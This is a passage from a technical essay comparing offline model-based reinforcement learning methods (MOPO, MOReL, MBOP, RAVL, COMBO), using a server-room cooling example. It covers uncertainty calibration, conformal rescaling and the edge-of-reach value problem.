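At 60° and 90°, the results varied widely between runs. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO cannot generalise to tasks that require states completely outside the log. It still did about as well as the average logged episode or better, as one would hope from a pessimistic method.

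MOPO did much worse on another benchmark, the "medium-expert" log for Hopper, the one-legged jumper. Half of that log came from a fully trained policy and half from a weaker one. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, copying the log scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. MOPO without its penalty scored 56.0, so the penalty seems to have made things worse here. This may be because the predicted variance was high along the expert's path, in which case the penalty would have pushed the policy away from the best behaviour in the log.

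The exact figures are less certain than they look. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, also citing the MOPO paper, quote 51.7 for MOPO on the same log, and their own cloned policy scored only 15. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that many offline methods had relied on undocumented tuning in the real environment, so reported scores are often not directly comparable. MOPO's scores used the rollout length and λ that did best in the real simulator, and the owner of a server room would need live trials to find those settings. *A Clean Slate* also notes that earlier model-based methods took the rule for when an episode ends directly from the target environment, which for Hopper means the model was given the definition of a fall.

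The Hopper result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program did not meet the theorem's conditions. The uncertainty estimate may have been too low on the learned policy's path or too high on the expert's, λ may have been wrong, or the training may have failed to find the policy with the highest penalised return. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. But the result does show that the theorem doesn't guarantee the program will even come close to the behaviour policy. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) still describes MOPO as often unable to recover expert-level performance when the log contains it. Lu and colleagues' gains from longer rollouts and larger penalties suggest that some of the early failures came from poor settings.

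The jumping result shows that the heuristic was good enough to separate useful new behaviour from model errors on one simulated robot, but it isn't evidence for the theorem either.

### MOReL's known and unknown regions

Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair *known* if one can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α, and *unknown* otherwise, even if the model happens to be accurate there. They then change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state named HALT. HALT is *absorbing*, which means the simulation never leaves it, and every step there gives the reward −κ. The planner works in this altered model as usual.

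In the tank example, suppose any action with too much disagreement counts as unknown. Opening the valve to 90% would then give the planner a reward of −κ at every later step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, that adds up to about −100, so a gain of 0.6 in immediate reward cannot offset it.

The proof sets κ to R_max, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. It shows that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of four terms. The table uses R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the largest possible shortfall is 200.

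| Term | What it measures | Example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε_plan | How far the planner falls short of the best policy in the altered model | 1 | 1 |
| 4R_max/(1 − γ) · D₀ | Error in the distribution of starting states | D₀ = 0.01 | 4 |
| 4γR_max/(1 − γ)² · α | Largest error in the known region | α = 0.01 | 396 |
| 2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ] | How soon the best policy would enter the unknown region on the real system, at step T | T = 500 | 1.3 |

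The third term alone makes this guarantee empty, for the same reason as in MOPO. It would contribute only 4 if α were 0.0001. But lowering α would also make fewer combinations count as known, so the best policy would reach the unknown region sooner. If the policy reached that region at step 100 instead of 500, the last term would rise from 1.3 to 73, and at step 10 it would be 181.

With more data from the same operators, the starting-state error and α can shrink towards zero, but the last term remains if the best policy does things the operators never did. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline method has a loss of this kind, and that MOReL's bound is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible one.

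As with MOPO, the program replaces the guarantee with a heuristic. It measures the largest difference between any two networks' mean predictions and treats an action as unknown if this exceeds a threshold. In the tank example, the largest difference is 0.4 °C at 50% and 12 °C at 90%, so any threshold between those values marks only the 90% setting as unknown. The error can still exceed α when the networks' predictions differ little.

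The method prevented visible model exploitation in simulation. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies on logs from partly trained controllers, with and without HALT, and tracked the real return during training. Without HALT, the policies for Hopper and two other robots improved, then got worse after a few hundred updates as the planner exploited errors in the model. With HALT, the real return rose almost steadily. The return in the altered model never substantially exceeded the real return, so it behaved like the theory's lower bound on these tasks, although a designer with only a log could not have checked this.

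### Hard stops and soft penalties

The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same plan. Suppose a plan contains one step with u = 2 and then gets 0.1 more reward than the alternative at each of the next 100 steps. Ignoring discounting, a soft penalty with λ = 1 leaves a net gain of 10 − 2 = 8, so the planner accepts the plan. With a hard stop at a threshold of 1, the planner rejects it. Suppose another plan has u = 0.5 at each of 100 steps and gets 0.3 more reward per step. The planner accepts this plan with the hard stop because u never crosses the threshold, but rejects it with the soft penalty because the total penalty of 50 exceeds the gain of 30.

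Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy may benefit from taking a few risky actions and then returning to situations the data covers well. That makes sense if the system can recover from a bad step. In the server room, an unfamiliar valve setting for five minutes can be harmless, since the controller can open the valve again. A hard stop is more suitable for a drug dose that might kill the patient, because no later reward should make up for that uncertainty. But a hard stop still ignores smaller errors below the threshold, and these can add up over a long plan.

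Kidambi and colleagues report average scores of 64 for MOReL, which uses a hard stop, and 37 for MOPO over 12 logs, including 108.7 and 23.7 on the Hopper log described above. MOReL did better on all eight logs from robots that can fall over, while MOPO did better on all four from HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end in a fall. A hard stop may suit tasks in which a single mistake ends the episode, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The programs also used different algorithms to train the policy, and MOReL's scores were averages over the last 100 rounds of training, while MOPO's came from the last round only.

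*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It subtracts a multiple of u inside a trusted region and ends the rollout when it leaves that region. The analysis sets the penalty outside the region to the largest value any policy could have, which no error can exceed. The uncertainty estimate therefore only has to be right inside the region, where there is more data to check it. The method still has to draw the boundary correctly, because an unfamiliar action that it wrongly counts as trusted gets only the small penalty.

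### Searching near what the operators did

Unlike MOPO and MOReL, MBOP plans while the system is running, using three ensembles trained on the log. The first predicts the next state and the reward. The second is a *behaviour prior*, a cloned policy that predicts the operators' next action from the current state and the previous action. The third predicts the return over a fixed number of further steps, based on what followed in the log. At each time step, MBOP does the following.

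1. It starts a large number of candidate plans from the current state, typically 100 or 1,000, and assigns each one to a single network of the ensemble.
2. At each simulated step, the behaviour prior proposes an action. MBOP adds random noise and mixes the result with the corresponding action from the previous plan.
3. The assigned network predicts the next state, while the predicted reward is an average over all the networks.
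4. At the end of each candidate plan, MBOP adds the predicted return for the steps beyond it.
5. It averages the candidates' actions, giving each candidate a weight of exp(κR), where R is its predicted return. (This κ is unrelated to the one in MOReL.)
6. It carries out the first action of the averaged plan, observes the new state and starts again.

Suppose three candidates for the server room begin with valve openings of 30%, 40% and 60% and have predicted returns of −3, −2 and −4. With κ = 1, their weights are 24%, 67% and 9%, and MBOP sets the valve to the weighted average, 39%. A larger κ would move the setting closer to the best candidate's 40%. Averaging makes the planner less dependent on a single overestimated return than picking the highest-scoring candidate would.

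MBOP does not penalise uncertainty. It avoids unfamiliar actions mainly because the behaviour prior seldom proposes them, and the amount of noise added to the proposals determines how far the planner strays from them. The predicted return in step 4 is learned from the logged behaviour, so the search scores each plan roughly as if the operators took over when it ended. Plans can therefore be short, which leaves less time for errors to grow.

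Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tested the method with and without the behaviour prior, both on swinging up a pole on a cart and on making a four-legged robot walk.

| Task | Log entries | Behaviour prior alone | MBOP without the prior | Full MBOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 5,000 | 229 | 606 | 803 |
| Pole on a cart | 100,000 | 567 | 832 | 834 |
| Four-legged robot | 5,000 | 796 | 562 | 974 |
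| Four-legged robot | 100,000 | 967 | 935 | 989 |

The prior helped most when the log was small. With 5,000 entries, which is less than two minutes of operation, the full method did much better than either the copy or the search without the prior. With 100,000 entries, the prior made almost no difference on the pole task.

The method depends on operators who behaved fairly consistently. On a log of half-trained and expert behaviour for HalfCheetah, MBOP scored 106 and MOPO 58. But on a Hopper log that mixed behaviour from many stages of training, MBOP scored 12 and MOPO 93. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold attribute such failures to the behaviour prior. A cloned policy that averages the habits of two shifts may propose a valve setting that neither used. If the log records who was on duty, training a separate prior for each shift would be a simple remedy.

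A search can also subtract an explicit penalty from its score. *WOMBET* (2026) does this during model-predictive control and proves that the penalised score is a lower bound on the true return. As in MOPO, such a bound can hold only if the penalty covers the model's error. Adding a behaviour prior would give the server room a second, partly independent protection, since the prior can keep the search away from unusual valve settings even when the networks make similar wrong predictions about them.

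Speed is unlikely to be a problem in the server room, which needs only one action every five minutes. On 2020 hardware, MBOP chose 40 to 106 actions per second for a simulated walking robot, depending on plan length.

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold also tested adding a new limit without retraining. When they penalised plans in which the cart crossed to one side of its track, the controller kept the cart on the other side while still balancing the pole. When they limited how high a walking robot could raise its body, the robot stayed within the limit only about 80% of the time. A temperature limit added to the search as a penalty may also be exceeded some of the time, so the server room would also need a separate rule that opens the valve whenever the air gets too warm.

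## Test the uncertainty estimate before relying on it

A test on logged data can show that an uncertainty estimate is too small even on familiar behaviour, and by how much, before anyone chooses a penalty strength. It cannot establish that the estimate is always as large as the proofs behind MOPO and MOReL require.

### Ranking errors and stating their size

A penalty has to be larger for bad predictions than for good ones, and it has to match the size of the errors. An uncertainty estimate can meet either requirement and fail the other.

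Suppose the server-room model makes five held-out predictions with spreads of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 °C, and the errors are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 °C. The spreads rank the errors perfectly, but each error is five times its spread. Now suppose another estimate gives a spread of 1.7 °C for all five predictions. Three of the five errors are smaller than that, which is about right for a standard deviation. But this estimate is useless to a planner, because it lowers every action's score by the same amount.

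| Test on held-out predictions | How to compute it | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Order the predictions by spread and by absolute error, then compare the two orders | Close to 1 |
| Coverage | Count the errors smaller than one spread, and smaller than two | 68% and 95% |
| Error-to-spread ratio | Divide the mean absolute error by the mean spread | 0.80 |

The last two targets assume normally distributed errors. The ratio is 0.80 because the average absolute value of such an error is 0.80 standard deviations.

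A larger penalty strength λ compensates for a spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but no single λ works if the factor varies. For example, if the spread is half the typical error at an 80% opening but a tenth of it at 20%, a λ that suits the 80% opening is five times too weak at 20%.

### A robot model with the right ranking and the wrong scale

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, ran these tests on RWM-U, a publicly released dynamics model of a four-legged robot. Its penalty is the standard deviation of the mean predictions of five ensemble members. The released log has ten 20-second episodes, recorded at 50 steps a second, with 45 state variables. Singh cut it into 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps, because overlap would count the same evidence twice.

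Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. Errors grow during a rollout, so a step counter would also correlate with them, but disagreement did better than the counter at every rollout length from eight steps up. On 70 shorter pieces of the log, it also did better than the size of the movement the model predicts, which takes no extra computation.

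The predicted spread was far too small. At one step, only 16% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, and the spread would have had to be 6.6 times larger to cover 68%. Over 100 steps, the coverage was 4.6% and the required factor was 31. Over 368 steps, the factor was 42.

MOPO's proof depends on the one-step figure, and a λ 6.6 times larger could roughly compensate for that. The growth from 6.6 to 31 matters more to someone who uses the spread as a margin around a whole simulated trajectory, for instance to check a two-hour temperature forecast against a limit. It may matter less for comparing plans, because Singh found that correcting the spread separately for each rollout length did not reorder the cumulative penalties.

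### Why the spread was too small

Each of the five members shares 89% of its parameters with the others. The shared part of the network summarises the robot's recent history, and each member has its own small final part that turns this summary into predictions. If the shared part gives two different situations the same summary, all five predictions will miss the difference, and their disagreement won't reveal it.

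Singh also trained new ensembles, some with a shared network and some with fully independent members. The first column of figures below shows the one-step mean squared error divided by the value the spread implies, so a ratio of 1 would be correct.

| Ensemble | Squared error relative to spread, one step | One-sigma coverage over 100 steps, members simulated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 174 | 33% |
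| New, shared network | 7.6 | 46% |
| New, independent members | 2.6 | 60% |

The figures for the new ensembles come from only four trajectories. On 20 trajectories, coverage was 42% with a shared network and 48% with independent members, so independence helped less than the table suggests. The independent members also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, which may explain some of the gain.

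A second cause is how the released code simulates. After each step, it averages the five members' predictions and gives every member that average as its next input. Suppose five server-room models predict temperatures from 24.0 to 24.4 °C after the first step. All five then continue from 24.2 °C, so the spread at the next step reflects only one step of disagreement, while the error keeps accumulating. When Singh made a small change to the code so that each member continued from its own predictions, one-sigma coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half the target.

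The third fault concerns the variance that each member predicts for itself. The released code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and minimises the squared distance between that sample and the true next state s′. On average this loss is

(μ − s′)² + σ²

which is always smallest at σ = 0. If the prediction is 24.0 °C and the truth is 24.5 °C, the loss is 0.50 with σ = 0.5 and 0.25 with σ = 0. The likelihood loss that PETS uses would have favoured σ = 0.5. In the released model, σ at one step was 1,827 times smaller than the error. Singh confirmed the cause on synthetic data with known noise: the released loss gave a σ 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss came within about 2% of the right level on average.

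RWM-U does not use this variance in its penalty, so the collapse does not explain the poor coverage of the disagreement. But MOPO's penalty is the largest predicted variance, which would be almost zero if computed from this model. A designer should check which loss the code actually minimises before using a predicted variance.

Timing errors can also spoil the test. The released evaluation code paired each state with the action from the previous row, which raised the one-step error by 55% compared with the correct pairing. A server-room log could cause the same mismatch if it records the valve opening at the end of each five-minute interval and the temperature at the start.

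All this evidence comes from one robot, one gait and one small log. Singh trained no policy, so the effect of the miscalibration on a controller is unknown. There is also no record of the released model's training data, which may have included the test episodes. In the new ensembles, testing on training episodes made no clear difference at one step, but over 100 steps it made the error-to-spread ratio look about a third smaller. If the released model was trained on the test episodes, its coverage on new ones is probably even lower than 4.6%.

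### When all the models agree and are wrong

In the heated-tank example, suppose that all five models predict about 70 °C at the 90% opening, with a spread of only 0.2 °C, but the tank would really reach 82 °C. At λ = 0.2 the penalty falls from 0.85 to 0.04, and the planner picks 90% (1.56 against 0.97). Only a λ above about 10 would change its choice, but the penalty on the well-known 50% setting would then exceed that setting's whole reward. Rescaling the spread would not be enough either, because the error is 12 °C, 60 times the spread, and even Singh's factor of 31 would give a margin of only 6.2 °C.

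Models can easily agree like this because they learned from the same log, usually with the same architecture and training method. If the temperature stayed near 70 °C at every logged opening, all five may also predict about 70 °C at a 90% opening, although the reaction runs away above 80%.

The spread cannot show a shared error of this kind, however many models there are. Write the prediction of model i as

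prediction = truth + b + eᵢ

where b is the error common to all the models and eᵢ is the model's own deviation, which averages zero and has variance v. The mean squared error of a model is b² + v, but the spread measures only v. In the tank, b² is 144 and v is 0.04. A sixth or a sixtieth model would improve the estimate of v without revealing anything about b.

A planner is also much more likely than a random test to find such points. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar valve schedules look better than the familiar one before the penalty. For 990 of them, the models disagree enough for the penalty to cancel the advantage. For the other ten, the models make the same mistake, so the penalty is too small to cancel it. In a test on randomly chosen schedules, the penalty will work 99% of the time, but a planner that compares all 1,000 will choose one of the ten every time. Lu and colleagues measured a milder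 version of this effect on HalfCheetah, where the estimates ranked errors less well in rollouts that exploited the model.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete for this reason. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. All the networks missed the curve there in a similar way. Their disagreement stayed low while their predicted variance rose, so the ensemble's error appeared as noise. A designer who removes the predicted variance from the penalty to avoid penalizing noise may therefore also remove the only sign that the networks share an error.

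Ordinary ensembles miss part of v as well. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh data sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble, whose members all learn from one data set. Using bootstrap samples did not fully remove the difference. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

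Larger networks may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that epistemic uncertainty can collapse as networks grow, possibly because a large network behaves like an average over many smaller ones. Averages differ from each other less than their components do. If each of five models were the average of 100 independent networks, their predictions would spread a tenth as widely as those of five single networks, but any mistake common to all 500 networks would remain.

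### What happens to the spread far from the data

An ensemble can serve as a warning to a planner only if its members' predictions differ where there are no data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the energy of carbon crystals, then compressed and stretched the crystals well beyond the training data. Quantum-mechanical calculations supplied the correct energy at each point.

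At first the spread rose as the crystals moved away from the data, though more slowly than the error. Then it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ways of building the ensemble, including bootstrap samples and random starting weights. A different type of network also gave overconfident predictions. For diamond, most of the correct energies lay outside the one-sigma band. The networks' internal units may saturate far from the data, so that the outputs stop responding to the input, but a check only partly supported this explanation.

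Tests on familiar data had shown little sign of this problem. The bootstrap ensemble's spread correlated most strongly with the error there, although it was often too small. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that this was because the training examples included consecutive snapshots of the same simulations. Although these tests involved crystal energies rather than rollouts, the same problem arises with a dynamics model when a planner proposes an opening far below any in the log.

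Most other evidence on changed conditions comes from image classifiers. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. A classifier that is 80% confident and right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.20. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion to images, each at five strengths. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Rescaling the confidence to fit undistorted images worked well for similar images but failed as the distortion grew.

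Later studies have broadly confirmed this. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a standard ensemble's calibration error rose from 0.007 on ordinary images to 0.206 on heavily corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%. An ensemble whose members share most of their parameters did worse, as in Singh's robot tests. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied natural changes, such as new hospital scanners, across eight tasks. Ensembling was still among the most effective ways to improve calibration, especially when they calibrated each member before combining the predictions. But improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under familiar ones.

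*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that rescaling on clear images barely changed the calibration error on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly, while a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. These results support using an ensemble of independent networks, but they probably understate the problem for planning, because a planner, unlike clouds or scanners, tends to select inputs on which the model fails.

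### Rescale the estimate on held-out days

If the ranking is good but the scale is wrong, the natural fix is to multiply the spread by a factor fitted on held-out data. *Conformal prediction* chooses a factor that guarantees coverage, even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the network is inaccurate.

1. Set aside whole days that played no part in training or choosing the model.
2. On each of these days, run one rollout from a logged state with the valve openings the operators used. Divide the absolute error at a chosen horizon, such as one hour, by the spread. This gives one ratio per day.
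3. Sort the n ratios from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. Call it q.
4. Allow a margin of q times the spread around each new prediction at that horizon.
5. Check the coverage on further days that steps 1–3 did not use.

With 99 days and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest ratio. If q is 4.2 and the spread is 0.1 °C, the margin is 0.42 °C. The guarantee requires the new day to be *exchangeable* with the 99 others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely. The new day's ratio is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, and at most a 91% chance if no ratios are tied.

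Higher coverage needs more days, at least 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list. Counting each five-minute reading separately would not solve this because, as Singh notes for the robot, the exchangeable units are whole episodes, not single steps.

The guarantee is also an average over all days. If 5% of days are very hot, the margin could fail on every one of them and still reach 90% overall by holding on 95% of the others. A designer who cares most about hot days should calibrate on those days separately, which takes more data.

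Singh fitted a multiplier for each rollout length on nine of the robot's ten episodes, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with each episode held out. The released model's one-sigma coverage came within ten points of 68% at all six lengths. Two-sigma coverage over 100 steps was only 84%, because very large errors were more common than under a normal distribution. For new ensembles on episodes they had never seen, coverage was close to the target in only 72 of 180 checks, although pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%. Multipliers fitted to one model did not suit another, so a designer who retrains the model has to fit them again.

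*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adds conformal calibration to a model-free method, where the ensemble predicts the value of a state instead of the next state. UNIQ divides the ensemble's disagreement by a high quantile of its errors on held-out transitions. A result above 1 counts as high uncertainty in any task, and the learner is more cautious in that state. On one Hopper log, UNIQ scored 59.3 with this step and 16.1 without it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each score comes from a single training run, and UNIQ's score for the same log in the main results is 101.6.

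Upadhyay describes q as a global scale factor, which gives no guarantee for any particular state. The coverage also holds only at calibration, since training keeps changing the values. Dividing by q also has the odd effect of making every state appear less uncertain when the ensemble predicts badly on the held-out data, because bad predictions raise q.

Conformal methods can also set the threshold above which a state counts as unfamiliar. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets it using states from familiar data, which guarantees that most familiar states will fall below it. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar states also fall below it, which matters more for a planner that treats every state below the threshold as known.

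### Why a new policy breaks the guarantee

The held-out days were recorded under the operators' policy, and a new policy makes future days different from them. If the operators kept the valve near 40% and the new policy keeps it at 15%, the ratios from the old days can't be relied on for the new ones. Replaced servers or unrecorded reasons for actions would also violate the assumption that future days resemble the held-out ones, but here the planner causes the change.

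The correction needs to account for states as well as actions because, as *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) points out, a new policy also changes how often the system is in each state. A controller that saves energy by keeping the room warmer will make the model predict from warm states more often, even if in those states it opens the valve exactly as the operators would have.

One remedy is to weight each calibration day by how much more or less likely it would be under the new policy. This can work where the log covers that policy, though a few heavily weighted days may determine the result. The method fails for an opening that the operators never used, because the log contains no days with that opening.

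*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage using total variation distances between the old and new data. In the simplest case, a distance of 0.3 means 90% coverage could fall to 60%. If the new policy takes only actions that are absent from the log, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions.

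Recalibration can also make the new multiplier wrong, because a larger multiplier changes the penalty, which changes the policy and therefore the states in which the multiplier has to be right. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews methods for this circular problem. Some guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, and one guarantees that repeated recalibration will converge, but not coverage after each update.

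*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds a safety margin before each new policy runs. If the calibrated error is 0.5 °C and the policy change can add at most 0.3 °C, the next plan must stay safe with an error of 0.8 °C. After the new policy runs, the method uses the resulting data to recalibrate the margin. An offline planner could add the initial margin only if someone can bound the effect of the policy change. For a large change, that bound cannot be obtained from the log.

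The designer can run two harder tests using only the log. The first is to remove all entries with openings below 30%, train the ensemble on the rest, and measure coverage on the removed entries. If coverage falls from 65% to 10%, the spread is unlikely to protect against errors at openings below the lowest in the full log. The second is to measure coverage on only the 1% of held-out entries with the highest predicted reward after the penalty, because a planner chooses actions by that same score. A model that fails either test needs a larger multiplier than one chosen using ordinary held-out days, or a firm limit on how far the planner may move from the logged openings. Passing both tests is weaker evidence than failing one, because a real planner can search among far more actions than the log contains.

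## Methods for when the uncertainty estimate is not enough

An offline planner can do worse with a perfect dynamics model than with a learned one, so model error is not the only danger. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated robots and left the rest of the training program unchanged. On a Hopper log of half-trained and expert behaviour, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1, on a scale where 100 is expert level.

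Uncertainty penalties have no effect in this test because a perfect model has no uncertainty. Methods that differ only in their penalty therefore become the same program. Its score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine logs, fell by 31% and 22% on two others, and stayed about the same on the remaining two, both from HalfCheetah.

### Values that no reward corrects

MOPO and its successors do not simulate whole episodes. They start short rollouts from logged states, often of only one to five steps, and rely on learned action values for everything that happens afterwards. Each stored step updates those values:

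Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. The update corrects the value on the left and holds the value on the right fixed.

Suppose the server-room log contains temperatures up to 25 °C, the temperature changes by at most 0.5 °C per step, and rollouts last three steps. A rollout can end at 26.4 °C, but no policy can reach that temperature in fewer than three steps. Such a state, which Sims and colleagues call *edge-of-reach*, causes problems.

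1. A rollout ends with a step from 25.9 °C to 26.4 °C, and the program stores that step.
2. The program updates the value at 25.9 °C using its current estimate of the value at 26.4 °C.
3. No stored step ever starts at 26.4 °C, so no reward corrects that estimate.
4. If the estimate is 50 too high and γ is 0.99, the value at 25.9 °C becomes 49.5 too high. Further updates pass on errors of 49.0 and 48.5 to the two steps before it.
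5. The policy learns to prefer actions that lead towards 26.4 °C, so more rollouts end there.

The damage would be limited if the estimate at 26.4 °C stayed fixed, but a neural network uses the same weights for neighbouring states. Raising the value at 25.9 °C therefore tends to raise it at 26.4 °C too, which raises the next target, and the values can grow without limit. An online learner avoids this loop because it continues from 26.4 °C and observes what happens.

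On a log from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, Sims and colleagues saw value estimates exceed 10 billion. The learned model's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards, and with γ = 0.99 such rewards add up to only about 400. For model exploitation to produce the same values, the model would have had to predict rewards of about 100 million per step.

The researchers confirmed the cause in a toy problem where a point moves around a plane with exactly known dynamics. Full episodes last 30 steps, but the rollouts stopped after 10. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to move toward places it had never visited. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and it eventually headed for an arbitrary one of them regardless of the reward. When the researchers corrected the values at edge-of-reach states only, which made up 0.4%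 of the states used in training, the policy learned the task.

### Why the penalties had worked

Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the log, where uncertainty about the dynamics also tends to be higher. A penalty on uncertainty therefore discourages the policy from visiting them, even if the model predicts them perfectly. Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties had worked mostly through this accidental effect on the standard benchmarks. On three logs, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with a direct measure of uncertainty about the values. The collapse under the true dynamics is better evidence for their conclusion than these modest correlations.

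A better model can therefore produce a worse policy. If the owner of the server room adds a second year of records, the models will disagree less and the penalty will shrink. The same λ may then no longer keep the policy away from states with uncorrected values. The program also differs from MOPO's theorem in rollout length. The theorem concerns the return over full-length rollouts in the model, but the program uses short rollouts and estimates the rest of the return with learned values.

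Sims and colleagues caution that the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem is the main source of failure there. In other settings, model error and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together. In a server room where the operators rarely moved the valve, model error could easily be the larger problem.

The result also applies only to methods that update value estimates using other value estimates at the end of short rollouts. MBOP, which searches for plans close to what the operators did, uses the log directly to learn what return to expect after a plan ends. This estimate may be wrong if the plan ends in an unfamiliar state, but the error cannot compound through repeated updates.

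### Pessimism about values

The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose is RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), which moves the pessimism from the dynamics to the values. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and updates each of them with the lowest estimate that any of them gives for the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Suppose five value networks give −60, −45, −20, 15 and 40 at 26.4 °C, where no reward has corrected their estimates. RAVL uses the lowest, −60. At 24 °C, where many rewards have corrected them, the networks might give values between −31 and −29, so taking the lowest changes little. An extra term in the training loss encourages the networks to differ.

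The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method at the time, with RAVL.

| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, half-trained | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, half-trained | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
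| Walker2d, half-trained and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With learned models, RAVL performed about as well as MOBILE on most logs, without penalizing model uncertainty. It also restricts the policy less than a model-free method that takes the same minimum over its value networks. A model-free method learns values only for logged actions, so its networks' estimates differ for any unusual action. RAVL also learns from simulated steps that use the policy's own actions, so its networks' estimates differ mainly for states that the rollouts reach only at the end.

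RAVL replaces one ensemble with another, and the value networks can share an error just as dynamics models can. It also offers no protection when the dynamics model wrongly predicts a familiar state. If the model wrongly predicts that the room stays at 24 °C with the valve at 10%, all the value networks will still give 24 °C a high value. Sims and colleagues suggest adding an uncertainty penalty where model error matters, and they kept one in tests with camera images because it improved the results.

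### Lower values for simulated behaviour

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, had already moved the pessimism to the values, but for a different reason: they considered uncertainty estimates from neural networks unreliable. COMBO trains a dynamics model and simulates the policy in it, as MOPO does. It then lowers the values of state-action pairs that are common in the simulation and raises the values of those that are common in the log. In a system with few enough states and actions to list in a table, each update becomes

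new Q(s, a) = usual target − β · (ρ − d) / (f·d + (1 − f)·ρ)

Here ρ is the share of simulated steps with a given state and action, d is the share of logged steps with the same pair, f is the fraction of training data that comes from the log, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose f is 0.5 and β is 1. If a 10% opening makes up 6% of the simulated steps and never occurs in the log, its value falls by 0.06/0.03, or 2. If a 40% opening makes up 30% of the simulated steps and 60% of the log, its value rises by 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67.

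For any pair missing from the log, the formula gives the same reduction, β/(1 − f), however accurate the model's prediction is. COMBO therefore needs no uncertainty estimate, but it cannot favour unlogged actions that the model predicts well over those it predicts badly.

The paper proves that, if β is large enough, the average estimated value at the starting states is no higher than the true average. The estimates for individual states can still be too high, and the designer doesn't know how large β has to be. Yu, Kumar and colleagues chose β and f without real trials, by picking the settings that gave simulated pairs the lowest values relative to logged pairs.

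COMBO did well on tasks that differed from the logged behaviour. On the jumping task, it scored 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. After training on a log of a robot arm opening a door, it closed the door in 98% of attempts, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL.

To explain these gains, Yu, Kumar and colleagues examined MOPO's uncertainty estimate, the largest predicted variance. For the jumping and angled-running tasks, they scaled the estimate and the true model error to between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line. The estimate predicted the error poorly, which they suggest may be the main reason earlier methods did worse.

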